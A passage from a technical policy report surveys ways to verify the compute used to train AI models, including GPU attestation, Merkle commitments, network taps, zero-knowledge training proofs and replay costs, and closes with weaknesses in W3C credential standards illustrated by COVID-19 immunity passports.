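Most TEEs are on ordinary processors, while developers train large models on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Training a large model entirely inside an ordinary processor's TEE is often impractical, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which proposes a workaround for older GPUs. The TEE holds the model and the checking software, sends the heavy arithmetic to an unprotected GPU, and recomputes randomly chosen pieces to check the results.

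Newer GPUs have protections of their own. NVIDIA's H100 contains keys that the company fuses into the chip at manufacture, and when it starts up it checks that its built-in software carries a valid signature (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)). Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, combine an H100 with an Intel processor to certify how a language model came about. For a training run, their system produces a signed statement like this:

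1. The host computer starts a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the TEE. Intel's hardware and software hash its contents before it launches.
2. The GPU starts in its confidential mode and exchanges keys with the virtual machine. This sets up an encrypted channel and ties the session to that particular GPU.
3. The GPU signs a report on its own configuration, including its built-in software.
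4. Software in the virtual machine hashes the model's design, the dataset, the training settings and the tokenizer (the tool that splits text into word fragments). It runs the training on the GPU and hashes the finished model.
5. The software passes these hashes, the GPU's report and the requester's challenge to the processor. The processor adds the hash of the virtual machine and a checksum that only it can compute.
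6. A separate protected program from Intel, the "quoting enclave", checks the checksum and signs everything. The result is called a quote.
7. The regulator checks the quote's signature and the challenge. It compares the hashes of the virtual machine and the GPU's configuration with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA, then looks at the hashes of the data and the model.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's next generation of chips pairs reports in a similar way. On these chips, encryption also covers the links between GPUs in one machine. The GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation checks succeed, so a machine that fails them can't start confidential work.

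The training data need special treatment. A large dataset doesn't fit in protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk that the host controls. If the software hashed the dataset first and read it later, the host could swap records in between. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record at the moment the training program reads it. Training programs usually read in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash, so they use a "multiset hash". It turns each record *b* into a large number *h(b)* and multiplies the numbers together, keeping the remainder after division by a large prime:

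MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here M_b is the number of times the program read record *b*. The product doesn't depend on the order of the records, but it changes if a record is altered or missing. The software also hashes each record together with its position, so the host can't supply record 7 when the program requests record 12.

However, a multiset hash doesn't match the ordinary hash that a dataset's publisher would put in a credential. The system can produce another signed statement that both hashes come from the same data. Producing this statement took about five and a half minutes for 1% of BookCorpus, a standard collection of books. If the time grows in proportion to the amount of data, the full collection would take a little over nine hours, but the developer would need to do it only once.

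### What attestation costs

An earlier system from the same research group, described in *Laminator* (Duddu and colleagues, 2024), attests smaller models on an Intel processor without a GPU. In tests, certifying a training run added at most 0.32% to its length, for a tiny model that trained in 11 seconds, and 0.01% or less for the larger models. But the slowest run took about 59 hours to train a model with just 2 million parameters, which shows why developers need GPUs.

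The newer system trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on one H100. With the dataset in protected memory, attestation added about three seconds to a run of nearly seven hours (0.014%). With the dataset on disk, the system had to hash every record during the run, which added about 24 minutes (5.61%).

| System | Longest training run in the tests | Hardware | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
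| *AIBoMGen* | Under 4 minutes | One consumer GPU | 0.4 seconds |
| *Laminator* | 59 hours, 2 million parameters | One server processor | 0.1 seconds |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | About 7 hours, 124 million parameters | One H100 GPU | 3 seconds, or 24 minutes with data on disk |

The percentages for the two attestation systems measure only what the hashing and signing add, because both groups of researchers compared their systems with the same job already running inside a TEE. A developer that currently trains outside a TEE would also face any slowdown from the TEE itself.

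Hashing may take up a smaller share of the time for larger models, because it takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the model. GPT-2 needed 43 milliseconds of computing per record, while fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters needed 311. The share of time spent on hashing and other measurements was 5.5% for GPT-2 and 0.8% for the larger model.

Signing adds proportionally more time to short jobs, because the processor needs roughly the same time for each signature. In the earlier tests, certifying a single answer from a model added 39% to 3,955% to the time taken. Duddu, in *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, recommends that the TEE create a new signing key, attest it once, and use it for all later answers. In the tests of *Laminator*, this cut the extra time to between 17% and 117%. The same method would suit compute credentials. A TEE could attest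 the key at the start of a month-long run and then sign a progress record every hour.

### What attestation still misses

Neither system was built to count FLOP, but either could probably be extended to do so, since *Laminator* can attest any property that a programmer can express in Python. The training program has access to the number of parameters and the number of word fragments processed, so it could multiply them and include the estimate in the signed statement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes an architecture that would track FLOP without counting the same work twice. That architecture is still a proposal, whereas hashing models and data already works on a small scale.

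A signed count would be reliable only if the program that produced it counted correctly. Duddu and colleagues point out that attestation guarantees that a computation took place, not that it was correct. If the counting code skips every second batch, the hardware will certify half the true figure. Somebody has to read the program, approve it and publish its hash so that regulators know which value to accept. The *Laminator* prototype hard-codes the list of approved programs in the verifier's software.

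The protection is also weakest against developers that own their clusters, the ones a regulator might most need to check. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all the ordinary software on the host, and they used an automated proof tool to check that such an attacker can't forge a statement. However, they exclude physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the memory wiring or swapping a GPU. A tenant in somebody else's data centre would struggle to do either, but an owner can open the machines at any time. Researchers have also extracted secret keys from TEEs by observing side effects such as timing, and anyone who stole an attestation key could sign false statements. The method also depends on trusting Intel and NVIDIA.

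The largest gap is scale. The 30-day run would use more than 800,000 times as many chip-hours as the GPT-2 test by Chantasantitam and colleagues. If each server holds eight chips, the run would need 1,000 servers, and a regulator would have to combine the statements from all of them. The multiset hash helps because each server can hash its own share of the data, and multiplying the results gives a hash for the whole dataset. But the researchers leave proofs of distributed training to future work, including how to handle a corrupted server.

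The cloud company's records could reveal chips missing from the developer's attestations. If the allocation log shows 8,000 chips assigned to the developer but attestations arrive from only 6,000, the regulator knows to ask about the other 2,000. The log doesn't identify the model and the attestations may not cover every machine, but a developer would need to falsify both to hide the difference.

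### EQTY Lab's records and notary

Most of the systems above use their own formats. The American start-up EQTY Lab is unusual in combining W3C credentials with a vocabulary for AI training. Its open-source library (*eqtylab/integrity*) creates hashes, signatures and credentials, and stores files under names derived from their hashes. The library also includes W3C's vocabularies for credentials (versions 1 and 2) and DIDs.

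The library also adds its own record types, including `DataRegistration`, `ComputeRegistration` and `MetadataRegistration`. EQTY Lab defines them in "context" documents, which software uses to interpret the terms in a credential. The library refers to its own contexts by their hashes, so nobody can change a definition without changing the hash. It also keeps copies of the contexts inside the program, so a verifier can interpret an old record even if a website has gone offline.

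The library's introduction names `ComputeRegistration` without listing its fields, so the type may differ from the compute credential in this report's example. In systems that trace how data moves, "compute" often means a processing step, such as cleaning a dataset, rather than a quantity of FLOP. A regulator would have to check the detailed schema to see whether the record has fields for the number of chips or their utilisation.

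The repository shows little sign of outside use. Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source software, dates it to January 2026 and recorded no stars (bookmarks programmers give to projects they like) and one copy by another user that March. EQTY Lab also offers a toolkit for the programming language Python that engineers can use to sign outputs and record how one file led to another (EQTY Lab's *eqty_sdk Documentation*). If the developer runs such a toolkit in its own code, it decides what goes into the record, so the regulator still has to trust the developer.

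EQTY Lab addresses that problem with Verifiable Compute, a hardware-backed "notary" that it announced with Intel and NVIDIA in December 2024. The notary runs in TEEs on Intel's Xeon processors and extends the protected area to NVIDIA GPUs, according to Hedera, whose public ledger EQTY Lab uses to anchor the records. If the system being checked complies with the chosen rules, the notary can issue what EQTY Lab calls an audit and lineage certificate, which a user can verify in a web browser. By July 2025 the company was also developing the notary for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips (EQTY Lab (2025)). The introduction to the open-source library doesn't mention the notary, so it doesn't show whether these certificates are W3C credentials.

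In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison (2025) presented the company's demonstration of the notary on MindEye 2, an AI model for medical imaging. A tool called Lineage Explorer displayed what the model had been trained on and marked the benchmark results that it had verified, without revealing the model's details. Morrison, who had regulated healthcare products during a 17-year career in the US government, said that companies still submit test reports to regulators as PDFs or even screenshots.

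That record is evidence about the origin and test results of one model, and a regulator could use the same kind of record to check a developer's claims about data. It doesn't show that the notary can measure the FLOP behind a large training run. EQTY Lab puts the overhead at 10% of compute. On the 30-day run, that would be 576,000 extra chip-hours, or three more days on all 8,000 chips. The company's figure may include the slowdown from the TEE, which the academic measurements exclude, so it doesn't show that the notary is less efficient than the research prototypes.

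## Evidence from commitments, network taps and zero-knowledge proofs

Hardware attestation offers the least protection when the developer owns the machines, and it requires a verifier to trust Intel and NVIDIA. Other researchers are looking for evidence that depends less on the chips. Most of their proposals follow the same pattern. During the run, the developer publishes hashes that commit it to its records without revealing them, and a device outside the developer's control also hashes the network traffic. Later, an auditor picks records at random, and the developer has to show that each one is genuine.

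Commitments alone would stop a developer from changing its account of a run later, but it could still invent a run and commit to false records. The network device makes this much harder, because the false records would have to match the traffic that crossed the cables. Random checks avoid the need to repeat the whole run.

These methods are less mature than attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts cryptographic proof of training among the least developed of the mechanisms it surveys. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met in California to discuss how outsiders could check claims about AI systems. The organisers' report, *AViD Workshop 2026*, lists evidence about training compute as a direction for future research.

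### Committing to a billion records with one hash

A training run produces too many records for the developer to hand over all of them whenever an auditor wants to see one. A Merkle tree lets the developer commit to all the records with a single hash and reveal them one at a time.

A developer with eight batches of training data can hash each batch, then join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair. Repeating the pairing step reduces the eight hashes to four, then two, then one. The developer publishes only the last hash, called the root. Changing any batch changes the root.

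To prove later that batch 3 was in the tree, the developer shows the auditor the batch and three hashes, called a "Merkle path": the hash of batch 4, the one covering batches 1 and 2, and the one covering batches 5 to 8. The auditor hashes batch 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the published root. The path also fixes the batch's position, so the developer can't present batch 7 as batch 3.

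The path grows by one hash each time the number of batches doubles, so for 2^30 batches (just over a billion) it has 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the path takes up 960 bytes.

### How many records to check

If a fraction p of the records are false and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of finding at least one false record. The table gives other values from *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

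| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

An auditor needs virtually no more checks for a billion records than for a million. If every record covers the same amount of computing, 3,000 successful checks would make it unlikely that more than about 0.1% of the declared work was false. For the 30-day run of 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 0.1% is about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, far too little to push the run over the EU's threshold.

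The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise a false record and that the developer can't predict which records the auditor will choose. Random checks are also much less likely to catch rare violations. If one record in 100,000 is false, 3,000 checks will find it only 3% of the time. Random checks can't reveal a run that the developer never recorded.

### A zero-knowledge protocol for training

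*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for applying this pattern to a whole training run. The plan uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For example, a developer could prove that a published hash matches the correct result of a training step while keeping the model's weights and design secret.

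The protocol has six stages:

1. Before training, the developer writes a precise specification of one training step. It covers the model's layers, the rounding of numbers, the order of the data and the way the chips share work. The developer then publishes h = H(H(specification) ‖ root of the dataset ‖ root of the starting weights), where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. The specification itself stays private.
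2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. This "genesis proof" links the commitment to software that actually runs. The developer can't prepare it in advance, because the auditor chooses the examples after seeing h.
3. During the run, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The developer publishes these in a chain, for instance on a public ledger, in which each entry depends on the one before.
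4. A network tap hashes the messages that pass between servers. In the stronger version, the tap is a passive device that the auditor owns and installs. In the weaker one, a network card signs the hashes. This would be quicker to introduce, but the auditor would have to trust the card's software and manufacturer.
5. When training ends, the auditor signs the last entry in the chain and reveals a random seed that determines which steps and values to check. The auditor committed to the seed before training began, so neither side can adjust its choices to suit the other's.
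6. For each chosen step, the developer reloads the saved weights and repeats the calculation on its GPUs. It feeds the results into a checking program, which compares them with the commitments and recalculates a random selection. The program produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes that the auditor can check on a laptop in milliseconds.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate the checks with a tiny model split between two servers. The first server multiplies the data by its weights and sends the result to the second, and the tap hashes the message on the way. Later, the auditor asks about one number in that message. The developer supplies the data and weights that produced it, with a Merkle path for each. The checking program redoes the multiplication, then checks that the same number appears at the right place in the message that the tap hashed. A developer that had made up the number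 afterwards would fail this last check, even if its own records were consistent.

The checking program tests 4,605 random values from each result that the auditor selects, instead of recalculating every number in a large model. If at least 1% of the values in a result are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most about 1 in 10^20.

The most useful feature for a regulator is a limit on compute. Before training, the developer could commit to using no more than 10^25 FLOP. Each proof would add the number of operations in a step to a running total, and a developer that exceeded the limit could no longer produce a valid proof. The program calculates that number from the specification, so the total wouldn't depend on whether the chips ran at 40% or 50% of their peak speed.

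Some ways of exceeding the limit would be easy to detect. A model wider than declared would have a Merkle tree of the wrong shape, and extra training steps would produce extra traffic at the tap. Detecting extra data would take a few more checks. If the developer used 25% more data than it had committed to, a fifth of the data in the run would be missing from the committed dataset. By the paper's formula, 21 random checks would reveal the excess with 99% probability.

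### What the protocol would cost

In the RAND paper on international agreements, Baker and colleagues gave a much more discouraging estimate for zero-knowledge proofs of training, with an overhead of about 500,000 times the computation of the training itself. At that rate, proving the 30-day run would take the same 8,000 chips about 41,000 years.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of about 2 to 10% for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs. The older figure is for proving the whole calculation, whereas in the new protocol the GPUs do the training in the ordinary way and the proofs cover only a random sample.

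Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also want their new protocol to check the GPUs' own arithmetic, including the rounding. Earlier systems convert a model's numbers into a form of whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed.

| Item | Estimated share of a $100 million training budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters, on eight GPUs |
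| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes further optimisation |
| Random checks and proofs | 0.33% | Estimate for one possible mix of checks |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |

Nobody has measured these costs on a run close to that size. The figure for checks and proofs also depends on how suspicious the auditor is. Proving one complete training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. The table assumes only ten of these proofs and about 10,600 cheaper checks of parts of a step. If the auditor wanted proofs of 500 to 1,000 complete steps, they would cost $7–14 million, which could more than double the total overhead. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion.

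Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that auditing only the FLOP total would cost much less, about $15,000–25,000, because it relies on the easier checks for extra data, extra steps and a larger model. This is encouraging for compute credentials, although the researchers say a formal analysis might still find ways to cheat that those checks miss.

Storage limits how long the auditor can wait. Each copy of the weights for a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so the plan is to keep only the latest 100 steps, or 81 terabytes. If a 30-day run has 100,000 steps, those 100 steps cover about 43 minutes. To answer questions about an earlier step, the developer would need to keep every copy (81 petabytes) or start from an older copy and repeat the training exactly up to that step. Alternatively, the auditor could audit each short window before the developer deletes the data.

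### Open problems in the protocol

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, while they expect special verification chips to take six to ten years. The 36-month estimate depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems. One is to produce a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the part of a training step that calculates how to change the weights, for a full language model using the GPUs' own arithmetic. Nobody has done this yet. Their first target is a model with one million parameters, and they say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol.

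Another problem is matching the tap's record to the developer's. The software that moves data between GPUs has no stable public message format, and how it splits up the data depends on its settings. Until someone standardizes the format, the checking program can't reliably determine where in a message a given number should appear.

The protocol covers only the pre-training of "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters at a time, or training spread over several data centres. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. That omission is a serious gap for EU purposes, because the threshold applies to cumulative compute and developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning after pre-training.

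The basic protocol also doesn't establish where the starting weights came from, even though the developer commits to them. The running total would therefore leave out any earlier training on a hidden cluster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention a check on the weights' origin as a possible upgrade, but it isn't ready.

Sampling also makes the protocol much better at catching widespread cheating than a single bad step. If 1% of the steps are false, an auditor who samples 1,000 of them has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing them all. If one step in 100,000 is false, the same audit has a 99% chance of missing it. One step barely changes a FLOP total, but it might matter to an auditor looking for a step that inserted a hidden behaviour.

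### Network taps between parties that don't trust each other

With a network tap, the developer worries that the auditor's device will leak its secrets, and the auditor worries that the developer will tamper with the device. A commercial regulator and a domestic company might agree on who should make the device, but rival governments probably wouldn't.

One answer is to build equipment that both sides can examine and accept. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, describes a scheme with verification hardware inside data centres and a separate, mutually verified data centre for privacy-preserving computations. It concludes that such a scheme appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

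Cankaya thinks attempts to build chips that both sides trust are unlikely to succeed. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build jointly trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The MIRI design therefore has no digital part that both sides must trust.

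One network tap design relies on optical splitters, pieces of fused glass fibre that copy a light signal and that both the developer and the verifier can inspect under a microscope. The verifier's tap hashes the traffic and sends out only the hashes. One splitter gives the developer a copy of this output, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving the building. The output then passes through the developer's own equipment, which resends it at a different time in case its timing carries a hidden message. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the developer hasn't changed the hashes.

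When the verifier later picks some hashes to check, the developer takes the original data into a sealed evaluation room inside its own facility. The room contains at least three small computer clusters: one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster reassembles the data and repeats the calculation, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match. If nothing is wrong, the result can be as short as the list of hashes checked.

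The clusters can do the heavy computation on ordinary, untrusted AI chips. A small, simple computer sends the chip the inputs but withholds the result the developer claimed, then compares the chip's output with that result itself. A compromised chip can't fake a match because it never receives the claimed result.

Cankaya would consider replacing the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical. An existing system needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. This is far too slow for proving everything, but random sampling helps here too. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000, could make about 11,000 such proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. The example concerns inference, in which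 a finished model answers requests, and training is harder to prove.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap in more detail, as a device that sits between a data centre's internal network and the outside world. The device hashes the contents of each group of packets. The developer could hide messages in packet address and control fields that can vary freely, so the device overwrites these fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule.

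The developer might still hide information in the AI's answers, because small variations in the wording are hard to distinguish from ordinary rounding differences. The researchers estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage. The researchers have simulated part of the device in software but haven't tested the full design in hardware.

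A tap at the edge of a data centre can't count the FLOP used inside it. It would mainly help expose undeclared work on a known cluster, since a secretly trained model has limited value until the developer can move it out of the data centre. To monitor a training run directly, the verifier would need taps on the much faster internal network or a boundary around the entire cluster. Cankaya also doubts that FLOP totals alone would reveal enough for an agreement between rival states.

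The MIRI paper is a working draft that invites corrections. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the design, says Cankaya asked it to emphasise that many pieces still need extensive work. The design also assumes guards, sensors and regular inspections at every site, which might be acceptable under a treaty but would be a lot to impose on a company reporting to the EU.

### The burden of exact replay

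These designs work best if the developer can repeat a calculation and get exactly the same answer. This is hard because GPUs round their results, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU often adds numbers in whatever order its parallel calculations finish, so the results of two runs can gradually diverge even if the developer is honest.

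A common objection is that exact replay would burden the whole software stack. The training framework, mathematical libraries, communication software, compiler and developer's own code would all have to behave identically every time, since one unpredictable component could make the replay fail. Some of that software belongs to outside vendors, so the developer can't fix it, and any update might break what worked before. The burden would fall on honest and dishonest developers alike, giving both a reason to move their work to unmonitored hardware.

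For inference, Cankaya argues that a developer can get repeatable results by avoiding calculations whose outcome depends on which part finishes first, and by recording the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divide the work and the batch size (the number of requests they process together) for each run. Only the batch size, a single number, changes while the system is running. Cankaya and colleagues add that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a large production model repeatable, with supposedly minimal slowdown.

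The reply is weaker for training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model repeatably, and it ran 1.6% slower with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% slower with sequences of 8,192. However, they divided the work in a way that is relatively easy to make repeatable. Frontier developers typically also split individual layers among the GPUs in a server. When those GPUs exchange large messages, the available repeatable settings cut communication speed by 64% or 89%. The researchers believe custom software could avoid most of this loss, but nobody has tested it in a full training run. Their estimate of 2 to 10% therefore leaves out a difficulty that most large runs would face.

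It also leaves out the engineers' time. A developer that changes its training code every week would have to keep checking that the new version is repeatable, and no benchmark measures the time this takes. Developers would also still have an incentive to use unmonitored hardware, unless a regulator can find that hardware by other means.

Even perfectly repeatable software wouldn't prevent every false alarm, because chips occasionally make silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If each error affected a different step of a 100,000-step run, an auditor who sampled 1,000 steps could find one to ten mismatches from an honest developer. A dishonest developer might try to pass off its own changes as hardware faults. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, but doesn't specify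 a procedure. Without an agreed procedure, the 95% in the sampling example is only the chance of finding a false record, and the auditor would still have to show that somebody falsified it.

### Putting the result in a credential

None of these designs uses W3C credentials, so the following use of them is an inference. An audit would produce Merkle roots, network tap records, a list of random checks and perhaps some proofs, all in specialised formats. An auditor could summarise the outcome in a credential that a foreign regulator or a company buying the model could read with ordinary software.

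For the 30-day run, the credential might contain the hash of the finished model, the commitment h made before training, the declared FLOP limit, and the number of checks that passed and failed. W3C's `evidence` field could hold the full proof's address and hash, so the verifier would notice if anyone replaced the proof.

A credential's claims should include the strength of the audit as well as its result. An auditor who made 300 successful checks and one who made 3,000 could both sign a credential marked "verified". At 95% confidence, the first auditor's checks rule out only a false-record rate above about 1%, while the second's rule out a rate above about 0.1%.

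How much the verifier has to trust the auditor would depend on the design. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier could follow the link, download about 200 kilobytes and check the proof without trusting the auditor. It would still have to trust whoever installed the tap, because the proof relies on the tap's hashes being accurate. An evaluation room produces no such proof, so an outsider would have only the signatures of the parties that ran it. In either case, the link is useful only if somebody has kept the evidence. If the developer deletes its saved weights after 43 minutes, a regulator who receives the credential a year later can check the old proofs but may not be able to ask for new ones.

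## Under-specified standards in immunity passports and decentralised identifiers

The auditor who signs a compute credential and the regulator who checks it will probably use software from different companies. Both programs can fully comply with the W3C standards and still give different results on whether the signature is valid, if the standards don't specify something that both programs must do the same way. This under-specification is the first of the four weaknesses attributed to the immunity-passport schemes.

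Under-specification differs from deliberate flexibility, bad design and bad implementation. W3C's data model is deliberately flexible in letting each verifier decide which issuers to believe, and two employers can decide differently without breaking anything. A design is bad when a precise instruction has a bad result. For example, a standard that required every laboratory to publish a hash of the patient's birth date would be fully specified but easy to attack. An implementation is bad when the standard is clear but a programmer gets it wrong. Halpin gives the example of JSON Web Tokens, a common format for signed messages. Attackers could trick some programs into using weaker cryptography than they should. The specification was corrected, but some programs still had the flaw in 2020.

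People often disagree about whether something a standard leaves open is useful flexibility or a gap. For example, the DID standard lets anyone invent a new DID method, which its editors regard as flexibility but Google regarded as a gap.

### One set of claims, many strings of bytes

Version 1.0 of the credentials standard recommended JSON or JSON-LD, a variant of JSON that treats a credential's claims as a graph in W3C's Resource Description Framework (RDF). In RDF, each claim is a link between two points, such as "test 7" and "positive". The links have no set order, but a signature covers a particular string of bytes, so a program has to choose how to write out the graph before hashing it.

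Suppose a laboratory makes two claims about a test, and its program writes them like this:

`{"result": "positive", "date": "2020-04-15"}`

The employer's program reads the credential into a graph and writes it out again in a different order:

`{"date": "2020-04-15", "result": "positive"}`

The two versions contain the same claims, but their bytes differ, so their hashes are completely different. If the laboratory signed the first version and the employer's program checks the signature against the second, it will reject a genuine credential.

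Sorting the names alphabetically would solve this example, but it wouldn't work for "blank nodes", which are points in the graph that have no name. A compute credential might record that a run used two clusters, one with 6,000 chips and one with 2,000, without giving either an identifier. One program might label them `c0` and `c1`, and another `c1` and `c0`. Both programs need the same rule for working out the labels from the rest of the graph. Canonicalisation means applying such a rule so that the same graph always gives the same bytes.

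The opposite failure, in which two different sets of claims produce the same bytes, is more dangerous because a signature on one will also fit the other. For example, a format that wrote the number of chips and the number of days with nothing between them would give "123" both for 12 chips over 3 days and for 1 chip over 23 days. Halpin therefore insists that the conversion be injective, meaning that different claims always give different bytes.

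In 2020, credentials that used RDF relied on a canonicalisation algorithm from "RDF Dataset Normalization", which W3C had not standardised. Halpin thought RDF was a poor choice for signatures, partly because comparing two RDF graphs can be slow. Halpin's paper overstates this by calling the comparison NP-complete, which would put it among the hardest problems whose answers are easy to check. Nobody has proved that, and an ordinary credential has few of the blank nodes that can make comparison slow.

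Issuers could already avoid this problem by using a JSON Web Token, in which the signature covers the text exactly as sent, with no graph to rebuild. Halpin would have gone further and signed a short string of bytes stating the test result. A careful programmer could build a sound credential on the 2019 standard, but verification software that handled only one of the standard's two signature forms could not check the other.

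### Definitions on someone else's website

Halpin's sample COVID-19 credential contains the line `"IgG": true`. IgG is a type of antibody, but software needs a definition of the term, so the credential begins with a "context", a list of web addresses where the definitions can be found. One address belongs to the credentials standard, and the other leads to a file of COVID-19 terms on a site for community drafts.

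Before signing, a program that uses RDF replaces each short name with the full address of its definition, as listed in a context file. If somebody later edits that file so that a name points to a different address, the verifier's program will build a different graph and reject a genuine signature. A signature over the raw text will stay valid after such an edit, even though the meaning of the claim has changed. For example, suppose a context defines `trainingCompute` as the operations in the final run, and its owner later changes the definition to cover the whole project. A credential for 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP signed as raw text would still pass verification, but the figure would now refer to the whole project.

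JSON-LD software ordinarily drops any name that the context doesn't define. If an issuer wrote `flopTotal` without defining it, a program that didn't check for undefined names would leave the figure out of the data it signed, and anyone could change the figure afterwards without invalidating the signature. Safer programs stop with an error instead. The risk is greater for compute credentials than for university degrees because issuers have to define their own terms for chips and FLOP.

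Halpin also feared attacks that had already made signatures insecure in practice in XML, an older data format. W3C's guidance for programmers recommended keeping the signature detached from the data. An attacker who can remove, replace or move a signature in a file may get the checking program to examine one part of the file while the rest of the software acts on another. Halpin argued that credentials using RDF are likely to be vulnerable too, but did not demonstrate an attack on a working credential system.

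### Community drafts and missing holder checks

A W3C standard must pass a review by the consortium's members. W3C also hosts Community Groups, which anyone can join, and these can publish documents without review by the rest of the organisation. In 2020 several essential parts of the credential system existed only in such documents. "Linked Data Proofs", which described how to attach a signature, and the specification of the `did:key` method were both Community Group drafts. Other parts came from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group.

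Halpin thought a government looking to buy immunity passports could easily mistake the whole collection for a reviewed standard. The collection was also hard to review because it had no clear boundary, so a critic who found a flaw would hear that another draft had solved it. In Halpin's account, security and privacy experts had not properly reviewed even the finished credentials standard. The paper's model of good practice is TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Academic researchers checked its security claims with formal proofs while the Internet Engineering Task Force was still working on it.

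The last gap was in checking that a test result belongs to the person presenting it, which the issuer's signature does not show. W3C left this check out of scope. There is a case for doing so, since a border guard and a café need different levels of certainty. But two programs can only carry out the check if they follow the same procedure, and the only one available was a sketch in the non-binding guidance. In it, the verifier sent a fresh number for the holder's software to return, but nobody signed the number, so a thief could still reuse a copied credential.

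### From blood test to employer

Halpin counted more than 15 immunity-credential systems under construction in 2020 and found only one academic publication with a detailed specification. It came from the Open University in Britain. Eisenstadt, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Antibody Test Certification*, described a prototype app and how a worker, a pharmacist and an employer would use it:

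1. All three install the app. It checks the pharmacist's registration with the professional regulator (the prototype only simulated this) and sends a link to an official email address. The worker photographs a passport or driving licence, and the app uses the document's number to help generate a DID. The employer doesn't need one.
2. At the pharmacy, the worker shows the document and a QR code. The pharmacist can choose to "burn" the worker's photo into the certificate.
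3. The pharmacist tests the worker's blood, which takes about two hours, and prints the result.
4. The pharmacist's app signs the result and displays it as another QR code. The worker scans the code and adds a second signature to acknowledge receipt.
5. The certificate goes into the worker's "Solid pod", a personal data store on the phone or a cloud server. A hash of the certificate goes onto a blockchain run by a consortium.
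6. The employer scans the worker's code, which contains the certificate and the web address of the hash. The app checks the two signatures, hashes the certificate again and compares the result with the blockchain. The employer looks at the photo, or asks for the original document.

Apart from the blood test, all this was meant to take about three minutes.

The comparison in step 6 works only if the employer's app produces the same hash as the pharmacist's did. To ensure this, Eisenstadt and colleagues had the app convert each certificate into "a canonical RDF format" before hashing it. But their description of the hashing doesn't identify the format, and no standard one existed. This did no harm in the prototype, because one team wrote all the software. A second company that built its own app for employers would have had to guess the format, and a wrong guess would have made the app reject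 genuine certificates.

Eisenstadt and colleagues also describe the final check in two ways. In their main scenario, the app accepts a certificate after verifying both signatures, but in their technical account, matching hashes establish that the certificate is valid and authentic. They don't explain what an app should do if the hashes match but a signature fails.

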